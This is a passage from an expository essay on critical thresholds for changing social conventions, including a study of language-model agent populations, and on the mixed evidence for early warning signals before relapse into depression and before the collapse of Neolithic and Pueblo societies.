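This tipping threshold is 30 per cent when b is 0.4 of p, and 43 per cent when b is 0.14 of p. Some people switch earlier because they expect their example to lead others to switch sooner. Andreoni and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped distribution of such expectations and predicted that groups would abandon blue if the threshold was below 35 per cent, and remain stuck with it if the threshold was much higher.

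This cut-off corresponds to the jump in Granovetter's model. Under the main assumptions, when the tipping threshold is 37.5 per cent, personal thresholds average 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 12.5, almost exactly the distribution at which the calm attractor vanishes in Granovetter's crowd. The outcome matched the prediction in 96 per cent of the groups. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and the norm survived although everyone would have gained from dropping it. The people who switched first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity.

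The experiment is strong evidence that the balance of gains and penalties determines whether a norm changes, but weaker evidence for the figure of 35 per cent. In most conditions the tipping threshold was 23, 30 or 43 per cent, so any cut-off between 30 and 43 would have fitted the results about as well. The 35 per cent figure is the share of people who must already have switched before an ordinary person gains by following, whereas Centola's 25 per cent is the share who must refuse ever to switch back.

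*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports a later experiment with 180 recruits, in which computer players acted as the committed minority in groups of 12. It explains the spread of a new choice by people's tendencies to stick with their previous choice and to favour whatever is becoming more popular. Centola's rule includes neither tendency, since it counts how often a person has heard each name and ignores whether that name is becoming more popular.

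### The same game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used copies of a language model in place of people. In each round two agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's instructions included a record of its last few rounds. Agents with no record showed no clear preference between the letters, but by the third round they favoured M, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. In all four models tested, more groups settled on M than on Q.

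The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. These are the smallest numbers that overturned the agreement:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

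Groups of Llama-3.1 agents that began in agreement on Q switched to M without a committed minority, so for that model agreement on Q was not an attractor. Both letters had the same payoff, and the agents in all the groups of 24 remembered five rounds. Under Centola's rule, each group would have needed a committed minority of about 17 per cent to switch, whichever letter it started with. The differences between models therefore come from how each model turns its record of past rounds into a choice, which an outside observer would not have known from the payoffs.

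These are small experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, and for most of them the researchers counted only changes within 30 rounds. Ashery and colleagues do not present the agents as substitutes for people, but their results show that identical incentives do not by themselves determine the critical share.

### Is there a critical share for a society?

Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more. Ashery and colleagues cite studies that propose 30 to 40 per cent for conventions about women in corporate leadership. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites evidence of changes in English and Spanish usage with as little as 0.3 per cent. These figures differ by a factor of 100 or more and measure different things. The corporate figure is the share of women on a board, which is different from the share of people who refuse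 to follow a convention. Early users of a new word may later drop it, and others may adopt it because of a dictionary or a school rule rather than those early users.

Committed people are not a random sample of society. In simulations by Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, only about a tenth as many activists were needed to change the consensus when they were very communicative as when they were chosen at random. Partisan divisions made it harder for activists to change the consensus. Supporters of the old opinion can organise too. In Marvel and colleagues' equations, if 10 per cent of people are committed to the old opinion, the critical share of people committed to the new one rises from 13.4 to 15.7 per cent.

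Social networks can determine whether an unpopular custom has an attractor. *Effects of mixing in threshold models of social behavior* (Akhmetzhanov, Worden and Dushoff, 2013) was motivated partly by foot-binding in China, which lasted for centuries and then quickly disappeared. In one of the paper's simulations, nearly everyone keeps a custom that most people would rather drop, as long as each person watches many others. If each person watches only a few, some happen to see several neighbours who have given it up, and the custom collapses. People's preferences also matter. In a model by Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), the same campaign for environmentally friendly behaviour can tip a population, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on how much people care about fairness and what the behaviour costs them.

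Granovetter proposed measuring personal thresholds in the field from the order in which people adopt something. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than ordinary regression when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But some of the characteristics could only have been measured after adoption had begun. The order of adoption also cannot show whether women were waiting for one another, because women who differed only in how much they wanted contraception would also adopt one after another.

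Random assignment avoids that problem. Elizabeth Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow studied 56 American schools and, in a randomly chosen subset, encouraged a small group of students to take a public stand against conflict. Disciplinary reports of conflict fell by about 30 per cent compared with the other schools, and the effect was stronger where the group included more students who attracted their schoolmates' attention. A small committed group can therefore shift a real norm. But the fall could be a proportional response to the campaign rather than the result of crossing a threshold. To find a critical share, researchers would have to vary the size of the group across many schools, from a handful of students to perhaps a third of the school, and then end the campaign in some of them to see whether the old behaviour returned.

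## Warning signals before depression and social collapse

Centola and colleagues could test how stable a convention was by planting people who broke it. Researchers cannot ethically push a patient towards depression to find a threshold, or rerun the end of a civilisation. They look instead for slower recovery from the small disturbances that happen anyway, which is a side effect of an approaching fold. If they could detect this slowing early enough, it would also serve as a warning.

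### How slow recovery appears in the data

The prediction appeals to people in many fields because they can use it without knowing a system's equations. Near most attractors, whether the system is a lake or a person's mood, a small deviation from the resting level roughly follows the rule

next deviation = φ × this deviation + noise,

where φ is the share of a deviation that remains one step later. It is also the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one measurement and the next. If φ is 0.5, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 1.25 in three steps. If φ is 0.9, it is still 7.3.

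When disturbances fade slowly, new ones add to what remains of the old ones. If a fraction φ of each deviation carries over to the next time step and the noise has variance N, the variance V of the deviations is steady when V = φ²V + N, so V = N/(1 − φ²). With N equal to 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases V almost fourfold, from 1.33 to 5.26.

To look for this, researchers take a long series of measurements, subtract any slow trend, and calculate φ and the variance within a window of, say, 30 days. They then slide the window forward and check whether both rise, because a rise in either one could have another simple cause. Larger shocks raise the variance and leave φ unchanged, while shocks that come in runs, such as a fortnight of exams, raise φ even if recovery has not slowed.

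In the cubic equation, measured once per unit of time, φ at the upper attractor rises from 0.14 at α = 0 to 0.42 at α = −0.3 and 0.83 at α = −0.38. But a noisy system usually jumps before α reaches −0.38. With random knocks of about 0.1 per unit of time, its typical fluctuation at that point would be 0.16, and the threshold is only 0.11 away. An observer would therefore usually see only the early, weaker part of the rise.

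Early warning signals have a much worse record than *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students, suggests. The paper lists successes with lakes, ice sheets, epileptic seizures and market crashes, and describes the advance warning across these fields as consistent. But in a meta-analysis of 126 ecosystems, cited by Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, signals preceded only 13 per cent of the transitions.

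### From a group comparison to one patient

In 2014 Ingrid van de Leemput and colleagues reported the first evidence of warning signals in depression. They used repeated reports of momentary emotions from 535 people in the general population and 93 people with depression. Autocorrelation, variance and the correlations between different emotions were higher in people whose symptoms later changed, whether toward depression or recovery. The psychiatric researchers Elisabeth Bos and Peter de Jonge replied that slowing down in depression was a great idea that still needed empirical proof.

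Their doubt was reasonable because the study compared different people. Someone whose moods always fade slowly may also be prone to depression, without being any closer to a fold this month than last. This is Heckman's problem of lasting differences between people again. The warning signal is a slowdown within one person, so a researcher has to follow that person for months to detect it.

Wichers and Groot (2016) were the first to do so, in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*. Their participant was a 57-year-old man with several past episodes of depression who had taken antidepressants for eight and a half years. He reduced his dose of venlafaxine from 150 milligrams to zero over eight weeks, and neither he nor the researchers knew in advance when the reduction would begin. He rated his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days, 1,474 times in all.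 The autocorrelation and variance of his ratings rose before his depressive symptoms jumped around day 127.

This is close to an ideal setting for the theory because the dose is a slowly changing parameter, but the case is still weak evidence for a fold. Coming off the drug could by itself make moods more changeable. The dose had also been zero for four weeks when the shift occurred, so either something slower than the dose was still changing or an ordinary disturbance caused the shift. Data from a single patient who relapsed also cannot show how often the same signals appear in people who stay well.

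### Hits and false alarms

Later studies followed larger groups, including some people whose symptoms did not shift. Helmich and colleagues collected the results. In the table, a hit is a rise in autocorrelation before a shift in symptoms, and a false alarm is a rise in someone who had no shift. Where a study tried several settings, the table gives the range.

| Participants | Ratings | With a shift / without | Hits | False alarms |
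|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults at risk of mental illness | Daily for 6 months | 26 / 71 | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day for 4 months | 15 shifts / 9 people | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| Adults recovered from depression | 10 a day, 3 days a week, for 8 weeks | 22 / 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Adults recovered from depression | 5 a day for 4 months | 19 / 18 | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| Depressed adults starting therapy | 5 a day for 4 months | 9 / 32 | 44% | 27% |

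In the first row, the signal was as common in people who stayed as they were as in people who became worse, so it did not help to tell them apart. The third row comes from a stricter statistical method, which also found few signals of either kind in other samples. The fourth row is the most encouraging. It comes from *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025), which reports on 37 people who were stopping antidepressants and averaged 524 ratings each. Signals in autocorrelation and variance preceded 32.9 per cent of recurrences, averaged over different methods of analysis. People who relapsed had more than three times as many significant signals as people who did not. The trend in variance differed reliably between the two groups, but the trend in autocorrelation, which bigger shocks alone cannot produce, did not.

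The therapy study in the last row shows how testing many emotions at once can produce false alarms. *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals in individuals receiving treatment* (2023) reports that autocorrelation rose in at least one emotion for 8 of the 9 patients who improved suddenly (89 per cent), but also for 20 of the 32 others (62.5 per cent). Of the 28 patients with a signal, 8 improved suddenly, or 29 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of all patients. The absence of a signal was more useful, since only 1 of the 13 patients without one improved suddenly, but 13 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Variance rose in about 11 per cent of cases with a shift and 12 per cent of those without.

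Wearable sensors spare people from rating their mood five times a day. *Risk Ahead*, a study of movement data from people stopping antidepressants, found at least one warning signal in 8 of the 16 participants who had a shift and in 2 of the 9 who did not. These results are about as good as those from mood ratings, but the sample was even smaller.

In all the mood studies that Helmich and colleagues reviewed, researchers analysed the data after collection had ended, when they already knew who had relapsed and when. A clinic would have to check each patient repeatedly as the ratings came in. Each check adds a chance of a false alarm, and a stricter criterion to compensate would miss more real shifts. So the figures in the table are probably better than a clinic would get.

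### A simpler warning

Clinicians have long known that restlessness and worry often increase before a depressive episode. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) tested whether a rise in restlessness alone could warn of a recurrence. They followed 41 people who were stopping antidepressants and monitored each person's ratings of "I feel restless". They detected a rise in 68.3 per cent of those whose symptoms returned and 26.3 per cent of those who stayed well.

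Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people will relapse. The slowing-down studies found signals that detected roughly 40 per cent of relapses and gave false alarms for roughly 25 per cent of people who did not relapse. At those rates, a signal would flag 265 people, of whom 40 (15 per cent) would relapse. Rising restlessness would flag 305, of whom 68 (22 per cent) would relapse. Neither signal is good, but restlessness detects many more relapses with a similar number of false alarms.

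The method behind the restlessness test comes from factory quality control. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, explain that it first records a person's usual mean and spread over a stable period, then updates a running average with each new rating, giving recent ratings the most weight. With their settings, a warning comes when this average is more than 0.55 standard deviations above the usual mean, and the first false alarm comes after 370 observations on average. That is about a year of daily ratings, or 74 days at five ratings a day. Real false alarms should come sooner, because the figure assumes that successive ratings are unrelated, and moods carry over from one rating to the next.

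The method can run in real time, although it needs weeks of ratings from a period when the person is well. In simulations, adjusting for weekends and unpleasant events brought the warning forward by up to 16 observations. The version without these adjustments also gives warnings before day 127 for the patient whom Wichers and Groot studied, using only ratings of restlessness. The best-known case of slowing down could therefore be predicted without measuring slowing down.

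Helmich and colleagues write that, in the slowing-down account, the average should stay constant until the shift. This is only roughly true, since the upper attractor of the cubic moves from 1 to 0.58 before it vanishes. A rise in restlessness is therefore compatible with a fold, but it is just as compatible with gradually worsening depression.

### Neolithic farmers

Archaeologists have no mood ratings for a past society, so they have to estimate its state indirectly. For Neolithic Europe they count radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more charcoal and bone. According to Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, Stephen Shennan, Sean Downey and colleagues gathered more than 13,500 dates and sorted them by region. Each date is a spread of probability over many years, so they added up the spreads to get one curve for each region. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition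 in Europe* compares these curves with the share of young people in cemeteries, which should be high when a population is growing fast. The two measures agree, which supports reading the curves as a measure of population.

In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) examined nine regional curves between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. In seven, autocorrelation and variance rose before the population fell. Summing broad probability distributions makes neighbouring years look alike, which could itself create autocorrelation. The team simulated this, along with uneven sampling and the decay of old material, and concluded that these effects were unlikely to explain the pattern. Downey told the University of Maryland that nobody had shown such signals for human populations before, mainly because "the data requirements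 are very high".

The choice of cases is a harder problem. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that in most regions the population boomed after farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years. Someone who predicted a decline in every region, without any statistics, would therefore have been right most of the time. According to the news report on the 2016 study, the team also looked for signals first and then predicted collapses with remarkable accuracy. That accuracy means little unless the test included a good number of regions that did not collapse.

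Studying only known collapses can also produce a false warning signal. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a fold but occasionally crossed their thresholds by chance. The runs that crossed often showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A run that crosses by chance has to climb out of its valley, and the ground is flat near the top, so it lingers far from its usual level just before it leaves. Boettiger and Hastings compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence.

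### Pueblo builders

The best archaeological series comes from the American Southwest, where dry conditions preserve timber and tree rings show the exact year each tree was cut. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses the number of trees cut each year between about 500 and 1300 as a proxy for building activity. Building came in four long bursts, which match periods that archaeologists had already defined from pottery and architecture. The paper splits the last burst in two, which gives five endings to explain.

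They think of the established way of life as an attractor maintained by conformity, elite interests and reluctance to abandon houses and rituals in which people had invested a lot. They illustrate this with an equation for average discontent that has the same form as the attitude network of Dalege and colleagues, with added noise. The seriousness of problems such as food shortages replaces information, and the pressure to agree with others replaces attention.

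Scheffer and colleagues identified the start of each collapse by eye, subtracted a smooth trend and calculated autocorrelation in a 60-year window, or a 20-year window for the two short periods. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before four of the five endings. To see how often chance would produce this, they generated 1,000 artificial series for each period with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations. The combined probability of the result arising by chance was 0.0038, and other choices of window and trend gave similar results. Climate alone did not explain the endings, since harvests had often been as bad or worse in the middle of a period without causing a collapse.

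Growth in the tree counts could also explain the signal. Suppose that building departs from its trend by about 30 per cent in a typical year, and that 60 per cent of each departure carries over to the next. If archaeologists recover an average of 5 trees for each year, chance differences in how many survive hide most of this carryover, and the autocorrelation of the counts is only 0.19. With 50 trees a year it is 0.49, although the society recovers equally fast in both cases. Scheffer and colleagues looked at phases in which the counts were growing, and their artificial series do not reproduce the declining effect of chance as counts grow. Variance also rises with the counts. Repeating the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen trees in every year would show how much of the signal remains.

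The fifth and most famous ending came in the late 1200s, when the whole farming population left the Four Corners region. Autocorrelation was erratic beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the short series may be too noisy to show a signal, but they conclude that this ending must have had external causes, such as drought and pressure from other groups. They may be right, but if they treat a signal as confirming a loss of resilience and a missing signal as showing an external cause, no result could have counted against the theory.

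*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two societies in the same region that transformed at about the same time. Only one of the transformations was critical. The variance of settlement sizes rose before both, so it did not indicate which kind of change was coming.

### Why the signal fails

Many sudden changes involve no slowing. Helmich and colleagues give two examples. A bereavement can push a person out of a healthy state that was as stable as ever, and stopping a drug overnight changes the conditions too fast for any trend to appear. In other people, the healthy state may drift into illness without becoming unstable. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022) found in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* that whether signals appear depends strongly on the particular system,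 and that the signals are very sensitive to noise. This undermines the method's main attraction, which was that it could be used without first understanding the system.

Researchers may also measure the wrong variable. A system slows down in one direction, so one person's approaching depression might appear in irritability and hardly at all in sadness. People also tend to use less of the rating scale as a study goes on, which lowers the variance when approaching depression should raise it.

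The timing of ratings matters even more. If a bad mood normally fades by half in two hours and slowing doubles this to four, someone who rates their mood every three hours will see φ rise from 0.35 to 0.59. Someone who rates it once a day will see φ rise from almost zero to 0.02, which is too small a change to detect. The number of ratings also limits precision. Near φ = 0.5, 30 ratings give a standard error of about 0.16, and it takes 300 to reduce this to 0.05. The person's life has to stay much the same during those 300 ratings, apart from the change the researcher is looking for.

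Recovery can also slow without a fold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, points out that in statistical physics critical slowing down belongs to continuous transitions, while sudden ecological collapses are closer to another kind of transition. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analyses three models of a honeybee colony in which foragers die at a slowly increasing rate. As the death rate approaches a critical value, recovery slows and the healthy colony shrinks to nothing. At that value the healthy and empty states meet and exchange stability, without a fold.

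Proverbio and colleagues then asked whether beekeepers could use the signal. In simulations it was clear after 10,000 days of records, but detecting it required longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. Temperature records from real hives showed the expected kinds of trends, but these barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature distinguished them slightly better, as restlessness did for depression. Warning signals are easier to look for in hives than in societies, because there are many similar hives and a sensor can measure each one every few hours.

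Defenders of the theory can explain a missing warning signal in so many ways that the theory becomes hard to refute. Helmich and colleagues make the same complaint about false alarms, which defenders can always explain as real shifts that the researchers failed to notice.

### What a weak signal is worth

Defenders of the method can point to an experiment that Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2011. They gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The experimenters knew what they were changing and controlled how fast it changed. Ordinary lake records give the method less support, as O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

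Defenders of these signals can also argue that a warning need not be accurate to be useful. If a false alarm leads only to a phone call from a nurse, while a missed relapse leads to months of illness, a signal that catches a third of relapses may be worth having. Smit and colleagues found more signals before relapse, and combining autocorrelation with variance or with other emotions may improve the forecasts. But the argument holds only if measuring slowing down adds to what the nurse would learn by asking whether the patient has been feeling restless. None of the studies so far shows that it does.

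Helmich and colleagues suggest causing a small, harmless emotional reaction every week and timing how long the person takes to recover. This measures recovery directly instead of inferring it from fluctuations whose causes are unknown. It would also be a much better test of whether a mood has an attractor that weakens.

To settle whether the signals predict anything, researchers would have to register their forecasts before the outcomes occur, specifying the variable, the window, the level that triggers a warning and the period within which the shift must follow. Helmich and colleagues note that there is no agreement on whether a signal two months before a relapse is a hit or a false alarm. The researchers would then count every warning and compare the forecasts with two baselines, the usual relapse rate among similar people and a simple rise in the average of one symptom.

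The closest thing to such a test is WARN-D, a Dutch project that *Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing* describes as following about 2,000 students for two years. Its protocol, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, includes slowing down among many possible predictors. More cases would make the estimated hit rate more precise. If the true rate is 33 per cent, a study with 19 relapses can estimate it only to within about 21 percentage points either way. If a tenth of the WARN-D students became depressed, the 200 cases would narrow this margin to 6 or 7 points.

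Archaeologists could approximate registered forecasts for societies that ended centuries ago. One team would remove the dates and place names from the Pueblo and Neolithic series and cut them off at randomly chosen years, many of them with no collapse in the following decades. A second team would predict which societies were about to collapse, and its predictions would have to score better than predictions based only on how long such societies usually lasted.
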